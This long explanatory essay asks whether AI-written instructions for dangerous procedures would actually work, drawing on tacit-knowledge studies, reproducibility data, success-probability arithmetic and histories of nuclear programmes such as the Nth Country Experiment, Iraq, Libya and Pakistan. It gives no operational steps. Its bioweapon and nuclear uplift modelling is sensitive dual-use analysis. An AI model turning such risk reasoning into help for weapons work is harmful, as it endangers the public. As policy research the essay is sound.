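# Hidden prerequisites in dangerous technical procedures, and how to tell whether AI-written instructions would work

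## What a list of steps leaves out

A hidden prerequisite is something a step in a procedure requires but doesn't state, such as a skill, a material, a measurement or sometimes a whole organisation. Almost every written procedure has some. In a bread recipe, lacking one might result in a flat loaf. Hidden prerequisites matter for public safety because a few procedures, such as enriching uranium or making a pathogen, could kill a great many people. Large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots, can now produce a plausible list of steps for almost any task. Whether such a list makes a dangerous person more capable depends a good deal on what it leaves out.

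Instructions of this kind were public long before chatbots. An editorial in Nature noted that the instructions for building an atomic bomb may all be on the internet, but the experience of having built one is not. Olvera's *Tacit Knowledge*, an essay on AI and biological weapons, starts from the similar observation that published protocols have covered most of the relevant techniques for decades. Yet very few people have completed either procedure. Part of the reason must be that few people want to, and that governments control materials and watch for anyone who tries. So the rarity of success does not by itself prove that the instructions are incomplete. Better evidence comes from harmless procedures that capable people badly wanted to copy and were legally free to copy.

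### Explicit and tacit knowledge

Explicit knowledge is knowledge that people can write down and pass on as text, figures or formulas. Tacit knowledge is know-how that people use but have not put into words, or cannot. The idea comes from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who became a philosopher. *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) starts from the claim that "there are things that we know but cannot tell". His standard example was the cyclist, who may have no idea how he keeps his balance, or a completely wrong idea, and still ride well.

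Polanyi argued that people can teach skills they cannot fully describe, but only because the pupil makes an intelligent effort to carry out the instructions. A pupil who succeeds has worked out something the teacher could not tell him. Polanyi thought the same was true of recognising things. A medical textbook lists the symptoms of a disease, but the list is useless to a student who has not learned to apply it at the bedside. Polanyi allowed that researchers can sometimes film a skill and identify the movements in it. A person who has learned each movement still has to discover how to coordinate them.

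*Glossary of Polanyi's Terminology*, by Gulick, describes explicit knowing as public, sharable and open to reflection, but always rooted in tacit knowing. On this view, no instruction is purely explicit. Gulick also quotes Polanyi's remark that an apprentice who watches a master picks up rules that the master himself does not know. If so, learning from a text would be harder, because people can't write down rules they don't know they follow.

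Harry Collins, a sociologist who has spent his career watching scientists at work, thinks Polanyi made tacit knowledge more mysterious than it needs to be. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to reviewers of his book on the subject, Collins distinguishes three kinds.

- Relational tacit knowledge is what someone could say but does not. Collins calls it tacit "for no deep reason": the person is keeping a secret, or has not realised what the other person needs to hear.
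- Somatic tacit knowledge lies in the body. Balancing on a bicycle belongs here. Science might one day describe it completely, though a description would not by itself keep a beginner upright.
- Collective tacit knowledge lies in a community, and people acquire it by living or working in one. Riding through traffic takes some, because it depends on what other road users count as normal.

Henry, in *A Clinical Perspective on Tacit Knowledge and Its Varieties*, gives a medical example of collective tacit knowledge. A flow chart for diagnosing a rash works only if the doctor can already tell a rash from a bruise or a burn, and the patient thinks the rash is worth a visit. Collins holds that people can in principle make relational and somatic knowledge explicit, but he sees no foreseeable way to do so for collective knowledge.

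The three kinds of knowledge call for different remedies. A better-informed text can close a relational gap completely. It can describe a bodily skill, but the reader must then practise it. It helps least with knowledge that comes from having belonged to a trade. Collins points out that the three mostly occur together and feel identical to the person who lacks them. Someone whose attempt has just failed usually cannot tell whether he needs a little more advice or years of training.

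### The laser that would not lase

Collins took much of this from his first published study, *The TEA Set* (1974), which followed British laboratories trying to build a TEA laser, a gas laser that runs at ordinary atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory had announced the device in early 1970. By the summer of 1971 Collins had found seven British laboratories that had built or were building one. He interviewed people at all seven, and later at five laboratories in North America. The equipment cost perhaps £500 to £2,000, and anyone who had built the simpler version before could build another in a few days.

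Several people Collins spoke to had tried to build a working laser from written sources alone, including unpublished reports, but none had succeeded. The laboratories that got a laser working had learned from a laboratory that already had one, through visits, telephone calls or exchanges of staff. A single visit was often not enough, because even the people who had a working laser did not know which of its features mattered. One British group built what it believed was an exact copy of a successful laser, could not make it work, and gave up.

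In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins described a detail missing from a laser's circuit diagram. The diagram was correct, but circuit diagrams do not show how long the wires are. A builder who had only the diagram naturally put a heavy component on the bench, which made the wire from there to the electrode too long for the laser to work. Another builder, who had visited a working laser, copied the metal frame that held the component close to the electrode.

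Instructions can also be stricter than necessary. For one laser model, the source laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very exactly. One laboratory found this impossible. But another British laboratory had filed the shape roughly from templates and an American one had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked.

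Less of this knowledge was impossible to write down than the story first suggests. Collins himself now says that much of what the laser builders lacked was relational. Scientists simply held some of it back. A member of the Canadian laboratory told him that an article always contains enough to show you have done the thing and "never enough to enable anyone else to do it", and another scientist said that he told visitors the truth but not the whole truth. In the 2021 interview, Collins remembered the journals as having very good information about how to build the laser. This is hard to reconcile with his 1974 paper, which describes the early articles as little more than claims to priority. The 1974 account probably deserves more weight because he wrote it soon after he interviewed the scientists.

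Collins did not claim that building a laser from text was impossible. He mentions a later article with scale drawings, photographs and manufacturers' part numbers, which an American university laboratory was using to try to build a laser as he wrote. The laboratory first telephoned its writers to check that the tolerances were right, and Collins did not yet know whether the attempt would succeed. His study shows that competent physicists with the published literature could fail to build a fairly simple device. It does not give a failure rate, because Collins does not count the attempts that relied on text alone. The device was also new, and unwritten know-how should matter most when a device is new.

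Everyone in the study who passed on the skill had built a laser himself. Respondents twice described failing to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never made one. An LLM is in a somewhat similar position, since it has a great many particulars but has never built a laser. But it can draw on the written experience of far more people than any go-between in 1971 could, and it can answer a new question after each failed attempt. The comparison is suggestive, but I would not expect it to settle anything without trials.

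### Kinds of hidden prerequisite

Written procedures have a few recurring kinds of gaps. A bakery scaling up a published bread recipe will encounter all of them.

- Materials: the recipe names flour, but the result depends on a grade or an age that the writer did not mention, or on a starter culture that no shop sells.
- Equipment: the step assumes a particular device in good order. Two ovens on the same setting can differ by enough to spoil a batch.
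- Manual skill: "knead until smooth" takes a beginner several bad loaves to learn.
- Judgement: someone has to decide when a step is finished, whether an odd result matters, and when to throw everything away and start again.
- Measurement: the baker needs some way of telling that one step has worked before starting the next, or the fault comes to light only at the end, with no clue to its origin.
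- Adaptation to the site: the water, the altitude and the weather are not those of the writer's kitchen.
- Scale: a recipe for two loaves multiplied by a hundred is not a recipe for two hundred, because a large mass of dough warms and cools differently and a machine has replaced the hands.
- Organisation: people have to order supplies, keep to a schedule and hand over the product of each stage in a state that the next stage can use.

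Measurement is easy to overlook because in some tasks success is obvious without it. Collins told Physics Today that a working TEA laser could make the laboratory wall smoke, so its builders could easily tell when they had succeeded. Physicists building early gravitational-wave detectors had no such sign, and they argued for years about whether anyone's detector worked.

The writer could have stated many of these prerequisites, such as the grade of flour, but left them out because they seemed obvious, because space was short, because he did not know that they mattered, or because he preferred to keep them to himself. Collins (2000), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire*, describes a case that mixed unstated details with lessons that were harder to learn. For about twenty years, a Moscow group had reported very high values for the quality factor of sapphire, which is high when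 vibrations in the crystal die away slowly. No laboratory outside Moscow could get near these values. A team from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow in 1998, and a Moscow physicist then spent a week in Glasgow, but the measurements still fell short. The Glasgow team succeeded in June 1999, after the physicist had returned for another week.

Some of what the Glasgow team learned from their visitor could be stated in a sentence. He hung the crystal on a much shorter thread than they did, and he did his exploratory runs in a poorer vacuum, which halved the pumping time. A published diagram had shown the short thread, but a reader could easily think the drawing was only schematic. Collins calls this "mismatched salience": the expert does not realise that he needs to mention something, and the learner does not know to ask. Other lessons were harder to state as facts. The Glasgow team had tended to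 accept a value after a morning of consistent runs, while their visitor would keep making tiny changes for days before he believed one. A text can recommend patience, but the team learned how much they needed, and what to vary in the meantime, by watching him.

When judging AI, it matters how much of the missing knowledge is simply unstated and how much can't be put into words, because a system that answers follow-up questions is well placed to supply the unstated part. Researchers disagree about how strong a barrier the other part is, and Revill and Jefferson argue that information technology has already partly weakened it.

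### The same gap in ordinary science

The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology, which ran from 2013 to 2020, offers a much larger sample than Collins's cases, which may have been unusually awkward. Its organisers set out to repeat 193 experiments from 53 influential papers in laboratory cancer research, and did not choose them for their awkwardness. *Reproducibility in Cancer Biology*, by Errington, Denis and colleagues, reports that the team could not design any of the 193 from the published paper without asking its authors for information.

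Seventeen experiments needed only a few clarifications, 77 needed some, and the other 99 needed moderate, strong or extreme ones. Most of the team's questions were mundane: which exact product the authors had used, how many cells, how much of a substance, how they had set an instrument, on which days they had taken measurements and how they had calculated the reported ratios. Most of this could have been put into words, but one laboratory answered a request for details by saying it had used "a standard procedure". For 136 experiments the team also had to request a key material that no company or repository supplied. The authors were willing to share it for 94 of those, but the team did not always receive it. Negotiations over one item lasted more than a year, and the team remade it. For 32% of the experiments the original authors gave no help at all or did not reply.

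The zero partly reflects a strict aim. Errington and colleagues wanted faithful copies with enough statistical power to test the original claim, which is harder than getting some version of the experiment to work. An experienced laboratory could sometimes fill in missing details from its own usual practice, and a person who cares only about the result would do the same. But a novice, meaning someone with little or no hands-on training in the task, has no usual practice to draw on.

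The team then published detailed protocols for 87 experiments, each of which had passed expert review, with the original authors invited to take part. Laboratories started 76 of the experiments. They had to change the protocol in 51 of those (67%) after work began, and could fully make the changes in only 21 of the 51. The project finished 50 experiments. Limited money and time explain some of the unfinished experiments, and some of the original findings may have been wrong, in which case no instructions would have helped. Even so, professionals working from complete written plans had to change most of the plans they started.

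### Uplift

The question for AI is how much uplift a model gives, meaning how much more likely a person is to succeed with it than with the best other help they would have had. If *p*₀ is the chance of success with the other help and *p*₁ the chance with AI, uplift can be a difference, *p*₁ − *p*₀, or a ratio, *p*₁ / *p*₀. The two can give very different impressions, as shown by some invented figures for people trying to repair a sewing machine.

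| Chance without AI | Chance with AI | Difference | Ratio | Extra repairs per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 2 points | 3.0 | 20 |
| 40% | 60% | 20 points | 1.5 | 200 |
| 90% | 92% | 2 points | 1.02 | 20 |

The tripled chance in the top row yields only a tenth as many extra repairs as the row below it, though it sounds the most alarming. The difference is usually the better guide for estimating harm, because multiplying it by the number of attempts gives the expected number of additional successes. The ratio is also unreliable when success is rare. It is undefined if nobody succeeds without AI, and if only one person does in a small trial, one more lucky participant in the group with AI can double it. The ratio does show how much AI changed the odds relative to where they started, which a difference of two points doesn't.

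Uplift has to be measured against what the same person could do without AI, which is seldom nothing, since people have search engines, textbooks, videos and friends. Someone who repairs a machine with a chatbot's help might have repaired it with the manual, in which case the uplift was zero, however good the advice was. Uplift can even be negative if confident bad advice misleads someone. This is why trials include a control group that attempts the task without AI, usually with only the internet. Uplift also varies with the person. A mechanic may already know the advice that rescues a beginner, but may be the only one able to use a more technical hint. Uplift also leaves out people who would not have tried without a chatbot's encouragement, so an estimate of total harm needs the number of attempts as well.

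### Accurate, usable, successful

People discussing AI-written instructions often confuse three claims: that the text is accurate, that a given reader could follow it, and that the reader would succeed. Evidence for one claim is weak evidence for the others.

The laser's circuit diagram was accurate and physicists could follow it, but the laser did not work. The equations for the electrodes may well have been accurate, but one laboratory could not carry them out. The cancer protocols had passed expert review and skilled staff could follow them, but two-thirds of those that laboratories started still needed changes. Inaccurate instructions can also work. A good cook who sees a tablespoon of salt where the recipe must mean a teaspoon will correct it without thinking and produce a decent loaf.

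Checking accuracy requires an expert to read the text, or a set of questions with known answers. To find out whether someone can follow the text, researchers have to specify the reader, because an instruction that is clear to a technician may be meaningless to a novice. Measuring success requires a complete attempt and a reliable way to check the product. Success is also the hardest of the three to infer from partial results, since a person can do well on each step and still have a poor chance of completing all of them. Olvera complains that most tests of AI in biology examine textbook knowledge and few measure whether access to a model changes what people achieve in practice. A success rate alone does not measure uplift, which requires running the same trial with a control group.

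## Why a chain of steps fails more often than any one of them

Suppose that every step of a procedure has to succeed, and that success at one step does not change the chance of success at another. If the chances for the *n* steps are *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on up to *s*ₙ, the chance of end-to-end success, which means completing every required step, is their product:

*P* = *s*₁ × *s*₂ × … × *s*ₙ

In *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, Olvera gives the example of seven steps that each have a 50% chance of working. Multiplying the seven probabilities gives about a 0.8% chance that every step works. She concludes that an unskilled person without very substantial resources would find it nearly impossible to complete the chain, and that the odds would stay extremely low even if an LLM helped with some of the steps.

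Hidden prerequisites lower the chance of success further, because each one adds a factor to the product whether or not the instructions mention it. If the list leaves out three requirements that the person also has a 50% chance of meeting, the full chain has ten steps and succeeds about once in a thousand attempts.

If AI raises the chance of success to 90% on three of the seven steps and does nothing for the other four, the chance of completing all seven becomes 0.9³ × 0.5⁴, or 4.6%. The attempt still fails about 19 times in 20. Even perfect help with those three steps could not raise the overall chance above 6.25%, the chance of getting through the other four.

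### Ratio and difference

In this example, AI makes success almost six times as likely but adds less than four percentage points to the chance of success. Because the chances of success at each step are multiplied together, the ratio depends only on the three steps that AI improves. Each goes from 50% to 90%, a factor of 1.8, which multiplies the overall chance by about 5.8. The difference in percentage points also depends on the remaining steps. The table compares Olvera's unskilled person with someone who already has a 90% chance at each of the four steps that AI does not affect.

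| Chance at each of the other four steps | Without AI | With AI | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% | 4.6% | 5.8 | 3.8 points |
| 90% | 8.2% | 47.8% | 5.8 | 39.6 points |

For the more skilled person, the ratio is the same but the difference is ten times as large. So a ratio measured in one group is a poor guide to how many extra successes AI would cause in another.

### What another try is worth

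Olvera's arithmetic allows one try at each step, but people who fail usually try again. If failures are obvious immediately and each step allows three independent tries, the chance of getting through a 50% step rises to 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. With the same instructions, the chain of seven then succeeds 39% of the time, about fifty times as often as with one try per step.

Extra tries help only if the person knows that the earlier ones failed. A baker can see that dough has not risen, but discovers that he forgot the salt only when he tastes the loaf. If one of the seven steps fails without any sign, the person tries it only once, and the chance of completing the chain falls from 39% to 22%. If no failure shows until the end, the person has to repeat the whole chain on each of the three tries, and the chance of at least one success is 2.3%.

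Someone who discovers a failure late also needs more attempts to finish. Here is the average number of step attempts the seven-step chain would take if the person could keep trying indefinitely.

| When a failure shows | Average number of step attempts |
|---|---|
| At once, and the person repeats only that step | 14 |
| At once, but the failure ruins all the earlier work | 254 |
| Only at the end of a complete run | 896 |

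Olvera likewise writes that people who skip checks discover their failures "three steps later". She adds that checking takes time and carries risks.

Feedback therefore matters as much as instruction. In the example, being able to see that the invisible step has failed helps exactly as much as advice that raises its chance of success on a single try from 50% to 87.5%. An LLM can suggest a check or help to interpret the result, but it can't interpret a result that nobody has measured. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a study by the research organisation METR, noted that AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own with software tools) also seemed to struggle without clear feedback loops. That impression came from reading roughly sixty failed runs by agents much weaker than today's.

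The 39% also assumes that the tries are independent, but someone who misunderstands a step may misunderstand it on all three tries. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an analysis of METR's data in which agents that attempted the same task several times got the same outcome every time in 83% of cases. If the tries had been independent, the figure would have been about 60%.

*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 467 tasks in simulated web services, with five attempts per task. Each model passed between 85% and 92% of the tasks at least once, but the share passed all five times ranged from 42% to 86% across models. Repeated attempts therefore brought the weakest models close to the strongest. But on 18 of the tasks, no model succeeded in 1,710 attempts. In each of these tasks, the grading program checked intermediate steps that the instruction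 did not state, and those steps look very much like hidden prerequisites. Wan and colleagues leave open whether the omission or the difficulty of the tasks caused the failures. Models asked for clarification or reported that they were stuck in only eight of the 1,710 attempts.

### Steps that succeed or fail together

The same benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for scoring models, also directly tests the product formula. Wan and colleagues gave the models single subtasks and chains of up to 20 subtasks from the same simulated services. The models passed 93% of the single subtasks. No model passed two of the eleven longest chains. On the other nine, the product of the single-subtask pass rates predicted 41% success, but the models achieved 74%.

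Part of this gap comes from the grading. A chain passed if the final result and any earlier steps it depended on were right, so a model did not have to get all twenty right. Successful runs on these chains typically used only 14 calls to the software tools. Wan and colleagues, who work at the software company Postman, attribute the rest of the gap to the fact that models that handle the early parts of a service tend to handle the later ones too. They do not separate the two effects. The result is good evidence against simply multiplying the steps' success rates, but it comes from software, where an agent can often fix a mistake easily.

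Shared causes are also easy to find in physical work. If a baker's thermometer is wrong, every step that relies on it goes wrong. If all seven 50% steps depended entirely on one shared cause, they would succeed or fail together, and the chain would work half the time. Shared causes across *steps* therefore make a chain more likely to succeed than the product of the steps' probabilities, while shared causes across *tries* at one step make repetition less useful.

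Differences between people are another shared cause. Suppose half of those attempting the chain have a 90% chance at each step and the other half have 10%. The average at each step is still 50%, but 24% of the whole group would finish, nearly all of them from the skilled half. Help would also make much more difference to the skilled half. Raising their chance at every step from 90% to 95% would add 11 percentage points to the group's success rate, while raising the unskilled half's from 10% to 50% would add only 0.4.

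This mixing can make a long task seem to get easier. In the example, only half the group passes the first step, but 82% of those who remain pass the second. The pass rate rises even though nobody has improved, because most of the unskilled people have dropped out.

Researchers disagree about whether a similar pattern explains how AI agents perform on long tasks. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a continuous version of the product formula fitted METR's results fairly well. In this version, an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that the task would take a human, so doubling the length of the task squares the chance of success. Human success rates declined more slowly. People completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half and more than 20% of those that took twelve hours, far more than a constant chance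 of failure would imply. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting their mistakes, or that the sample might have mixed people of different ability.

Ord revised this view in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* in February 2026, after Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible model to the data. Agents, too, did better on very long tasks than a constant failure rate predicts, and Ord concluded that their failure rate falls as they work through a task. Zhao shows that the data Ord relied on cannot establish this, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant failure rate, can produce the same curve. Repeated runs of the same task are more informative, and for five leading models in an older METR release they suggest, if anything, that failure rates rise during a task. That result depends on assumptions that Zhao says the data cannot verify. Whatever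 the cause, extrapolating from short tasks at a constant failure rate can make success on a long chain look too unlikely.

### Many people, limited means and other routes

If a hundred people independently attempt Olvera's chain at 0.8% each, the chance that at least one succeeds is 54%. At 4.6% each, it is 99%. With that many attempts, AI help can make it almost certain that someone succeeds, even if each person is still likely to fail. But there may be far fewer attempts, and they are not independent if everyone follows the same faulty instructions.

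A small difference in probability can matter even when few people try, if the harm is large enough. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, models the risk of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker. It considers AI that enables another 10% of people with a science or engineering degree to make a pathogen of a certain complexity and helps them plan an attack. The annual probability of such an epidemic might then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. The report equates this increase of less than one percentage point to 12,000 additional expected deaths a year. The estimate itself depends on a chain of assumptions, including how many people would try.

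Time and money limit how often anyone can try. Suppose the person has time for ten step attempts in total, failures show at once, and only the failed step needs repeating. The seven-step chain then succeeds 17% of the time, compared with 94% if the person has time for twenty attempts. So an AI that halved the time each attempt takes could provide a great deal of uplift without making any single attempt more likely to work. In practice, some limits would remain, since supplies can spoil and a longer project gives others more time to notice it.

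People can also switch routes. A four-step route with a 50% chance of success at each step works 6.25% of the time, more often than the seven-step route does even after AI has raised three of its steps to 90%. A test that scores help with each step of a fixed list would miss the uplift from switching routes.

Downes and Hobbs (2017) make a broader version of this objection in *Nuclear terrorism and virtual risk*. Many analysts of terrorism use event trees, diagrams that assign a probability to each branch and multiply the probabilities along a path. Engineers developed event trees for machines, but terrorists change their plans in response to defences. After airports installed metal detectors, hijackings fell but hostage-taking and assassination attempts rose. In *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, the National Academies also judged event trees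 insufficient on their own for modelling intelligent adversaries. However, adaptation does not always make the original procedure more likely, because someone who finds an easier way to do harm may abandon the difficult one.

### Which assumptions lead to which conclusion

The 50% is the weakest number in the calculation. Olvera offers it as an illustration, and small changes to it have large effects on the overall chance of success: seven steps at 40% each give 0.2%, at 60% they give 2.8%, and at 80% they give 21%. The number of steps is just as easy to change. Splitting each of the seven in two and giving all fourteen a 50% chance lowers the overall chance to 0.006% for the same work.

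In public administration, Pressman and Wildavsky multiplied the chances of the separate approvals that a US federal programme needs, and got a result so low that any programme's success seemed paradoxical. Alexander objected in *Improbable Implementation* (1989) that the result depended on the model's assumptions and that the probabilities had no empirical basis. Downes and Hobbs found the same weakness in work on nuclear terrorism, where published estimates of the annual chance of an attack range from one in three billion to more than one in two. One well-known model gave a group that sought nuclear material on the black market a 20% chance of getting it, based on evidence from two groups that had both failed.

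| Assumption about | Makes success look unlikely | Makes success look likely |
|---|---|---|
| Failed steps | One try only | Cheap repetition |
| Feedback | Failures show late | Failures show at once |
| Repeated tries | The same mistake recurs | Each try is a fresh chance |
| Links between steps | Independent | Shared causes, such as one person's skill |
| The written list | Requirements are missing | Some steps are unnecessary |
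| The people | Few, and all unskilled | Many, or some already skilled |
| The route | Fixed | Open to change |

Olvera's reassuring conclusion is strongest for a lone novice with little money and no good way to check results. It is much weaker for a skilled group with time to repeat its work, because a little advice at the right step could help such a group a good deal.

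## Nuclear programmes that had the documents

Nobody can run trials of a nuclear weapons programme to measure the chances in such a calculation. But several governments have tried to build a bomb using published science, stolen or donated drawings, or bought equipment, and enough of their history is public to compare what they had with what they achieved. One American laboratory also ran something close to a trial, though only of the design work.

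### A bomb from the library

In the spring of 1964 the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, asked two physicists who had just finished their doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a nuclear weapon from public sources. American officials worried about the "Nth country", whichever state would get the bomb next, and the laboratory named the project the Nth Country Experiment. A third physicist, Robert Selden, joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left a year later. The National Security Archive (2025), which publishes declassified government records, has put the surviving documents online.

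*Postshot Activities of the Nth Country Experiment* (Dobson, Selden and Frank, 1969) reports that the physicists could read anything unclassified. They could also ask Livermore's staff for calculations and experiments, as long as these relied only on openly published techniques. Every request and answer had to be in writing, because a raised eyebrow might have revealed that the physicists were on the wrong track. The staff answered what the physicists asked and volunteered nothing. James Frank, the weapons designer who introduced the briefings, compared them to a New Englander who confirms to a tourist that the road goes to Boston but doesn't mention that the tourist is driving away from it. The physicists later said that coming up with the right questions had seemed to be a major part of the problem.

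The laboratory had expected the work to take a year. The physicists submitted their final design in December 1966, after about three person-years of work, almost half of which went into the final report and other documentation. None of them had training in the specialised physics the task required when they started. But when asked whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank suggested not, because these three were in the top quarter of Americans with a physics doctorate.

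It is still unclear how good the design was. Nobody built it, so the laboratory calculated how it would have performed. In *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, Wellerstein (2012), a historian of nuclear secrecy, notes that censors have removed most of the evaluation. In what remains, the reviewers write that Livermore's own calculations did not match the physicists' figures, and that confidence in the expected size of the explosion seemed unwarranted. Wellerstein concludes that there is no evidence the design was a success, and he suspects the explosion would have fallen well short of the goal.

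The 1969 report, declassified after Wellerstein wrote, counts somewhat against him because it includes a 1968 briefing in which Frank calls the experiment successful, though Frank does not define success in the public parts. Decades later, Dobson remembered Frank telling him that the explosion would have been "on the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima". The details of this memory may not be reliable, because Dobson recalled learning the result only after his final briefing at Livermore, while according to the 1969 report the laboratory gave the physicists their test results in April 1967. The design would most likely have produced a nuclear explosion, but its size is uncertain.

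The organisers deliberately left out engineering, fabrication and the production of the nuclear material. According to an appendix to the laboratory's report, that production was the major expense, and the plants would cost about $60 million in the prices of the time, plus $10 million a year to run with several hundred staff. The experiment therefore tested whether capable readers could turn the open literature into a sound plan, but not whether anyone could carry it out. If they could produce such a plan by 1966, secrecy about the basic design was already a weak barrier to a determined state. An AI model that supplied a similar design would save such a state a few person-years out of a far larger effort.

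### Why "enrich the uranium" is not a step

Less than one per cent of natural uranium is the isotope, or variety of the atom, that a uranium bomb needs. The isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reactions and differ only slightly in weight, so each separating machine changes the mixture very little. A plant therefore needs a great many precisely made machines running together for a long time, which a written procedure may cover in a single line.

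Getting one machine to work teaches something essential, but not how to run a large number of them. A bakery with a thousand ovens, each lasting three years on average, would lose nearly one a day. It would need people to find the faults, make the repairs and keep the other ovens going, and someone would have to hire, train and pay them.

During the Second World War, uranium enrichment in the United States used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit, then a heavily industrial city. The comparison comes from R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT, whom Milan (2025) quotes in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons*. After a year of operation, the country still had only enough enriched uranium for the Hiroshima bomb, according to Dennis in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in a CIA journal. Later machines need much less power, but a national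 programme can still require large numbers of them. Iran had 19,000 by 2014, Jenkins writes in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*.

Even an experienced industry can fail to turn an enrichment method into a plant worth running. In *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies*, Acton describes an American programme to enrich uranium with lasers. The company in charge abandoned it in 1999, after 27 years and more than $2 billion. But the company wanted a commercial plant, and a government that wanted a weapon might have accepted a higher cost.

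### Iraq, Libya and Pakistan

The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer has written the most detailed comparison of the Iraqi and Libyan programmes. According to the Wilson Center's *Unclear Physics*, she drew on archives, fieldwork and interviews with scientists and decision makers from both states.

Iraq began its nuclear weapons programme with very little outside help. Saddam Hussein ordered the programme after Israel bombed an Iraqi research reactor in June 1981. In Good Authority's *Why North Korea succeeded at getting nuclear weapons* (2018), Braut-Hegghammer writes that Saddam told his scientists to choose technologies they could master and to avoid seeking help abroad. They chose old, inefficient methods, including a type of machine the United States had used in the Second World War, and learned by trial and error.

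Poor management delayed Iraq's programme by years. *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2016) describes competing agencies that blamed each other for delays, and scientists who spent days in meetings. In 1985 the leading scientists promised Saddam a major breakthrough by 1990 without saying what it would be. By 1987 it was clear they would miss the date, but at first nobody was willing to tell him. The programme began to make progress after a reorganisation, and its new head, Saddam's son-in-law, ignored the ban on foreign help and bought equipment abroad. Braut-Hegghammer thinks Iraq's own years of trial and error had prepared it well to use this equipment.

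The 1991 Gulf War ended the programme before it produced a bomb. Braut-Hegghammer judges that Iraq would most likely have had one by the mid-1990s if Saddam had not invaded Kuwait, but this is an informed guess about a programme with a record of missed deadlines. Dennis says Iraq might have built a bomb eventually, but could never have built many with the wartime method.

Libya relied much more on buying. It pursued nuclear weapons for about three decades and, in Braut-Hegghammer's account, never came close. Its scientists worked on enrichment machines throughout the 1980s without results. The country had too few scientists and engineers, partly because Muammar Gaddafi saw higher education in science as a source of opposition, and it had to hire foreigners. Salaries were low, the oil industry competed for the best people, and scientists often did not come to work. Some expensive equipment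 broke and nobody knew how to repair it. Staff left other equipment in its packaging because they feared the unsteady electricity supply would damage it.

Libya later bought nuclear technology from A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani who had worked for the European enrichment company Urenco. According to Dennis, Khan apparently promised a complete, ready-to-use system. Dennis doubts that anyone in Libya could have used it, and thinks the country would have depended on its supplier for every skill it lacked. The Good Authority article says that Khan sold the Libyans old equipment that they struggled to operate, but that their main problem was a lack of resources at home. Better instructions might have told Libyan staff how to protect a machine from an unsteady power supply, but would not have stopped absenteeism. Gaddafi gave up the programme in 2003.

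Pakistan, unlike the other two, got the bomb. Relying on press reports, Dennis writes that it acquired its knowledge of enrichment through Khan's work at Urenco. China then apparently gave it drawings of a weapon in 1982, along with enough enriched uranium for two bombs. If so, Pakistan had the drawings, someone with experience of the industry, and the material that is usually hardest to get. Yet Dennis thinks the gift had little effect on the programme's speed, because Pakistan's engineers still had to learn for themselves how to build what the drawings showed. This is closer to a judgement than a finding, because he does not estimate how long they would have taken without the drawings.

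| Country | Help from outside | People | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | Little at first, then equipment bought in the late 1980s | Well-supported scientists, poorly managed | 1981 to 1991 | No bomb |
| Libya | Equipment, some of it old, and the promise of a complete system | Too few, and often absent | About three decades, to 2003 | No bomb, and never close |
| Pakistan | Reportedly weapon drawings and enriched uranium from China | Included Khan, who had worked in the enrichment industry | At most 16 years from the reported gift to the first tests in 1998 | Nuclear weapons |

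Pakistan's 16 years are an upper limit, because a country can have a weapon long before it tests one.

The comparison suggests that a country's own abilities mattered more than how much it bought. Braut-Hegghammer argues that the Iraqi and Libyan programmes failed because both leaders weakened state institutions to keep power for themselves, which left nobody able to plan and review a complicated project. North Korea fits this explanation poorly, because it built nuclear weapons despite also having a dictator and weak institutions. Braut-Hegghammer attributes its success to the expertise it had built up since the 1960s and to Kim Jong Un, who made the weapons his first priority, protected scientists from his purges and tolerated their failures. The speaker in the Belfer Center's *Explaining North Korea's Unlikely Success* proposes instead that such a regime does better when it faces no serious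 challenge at home. Scholars still disagree about the case, as 38 North's *Why North Korea Got the Bomb (And Iran Did Not, for Now)* (2026) shows.

### Could the knowledge be lost?

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue that nuclear weapons could be uninvented in an "important (though qualified)" sense. In their account, working weapons depend on know-how that people carry in their heads, which could disappear with those people. Textbooks of nuclear physics would survive disarmament. But if design work stopped and no new generation learned it from the old one, anyone who later wanted a weapon would have to reinvent much of it.

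Mackenzie and Spinardi present their historical evidence most accessibly in a newspaper version, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* During the war, leading physicists expected the bomb to be easy to design once the nuclear material was available. One of them, Eugene Wigner, advised a colleague not to join the design laboratory at Los Alamos for that reason. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff, many of them for engineering tasks that the physicists had underestimated.

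In June 1945 a spy at Los Alamos gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the atomic bomb. Soviet physicists set out to reproduce it with Stalin's full support, but needed four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Britain also tried to copy the bomb. Although several British scientists had worked on the original, Britain too took longer than the wartime project and ended up with a significantly different design.

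These durations reflect more than a lack of tacit knowledge. Mackenzie and Spinardi acknowledge that the Soviet Union also had to produce the nuclear material in a country devastated by the war. Dennis likewise says that the stolen plans still required an entire nuclear industry. If building that industry would have taken four years anyway, gaps in the description may have added no time.

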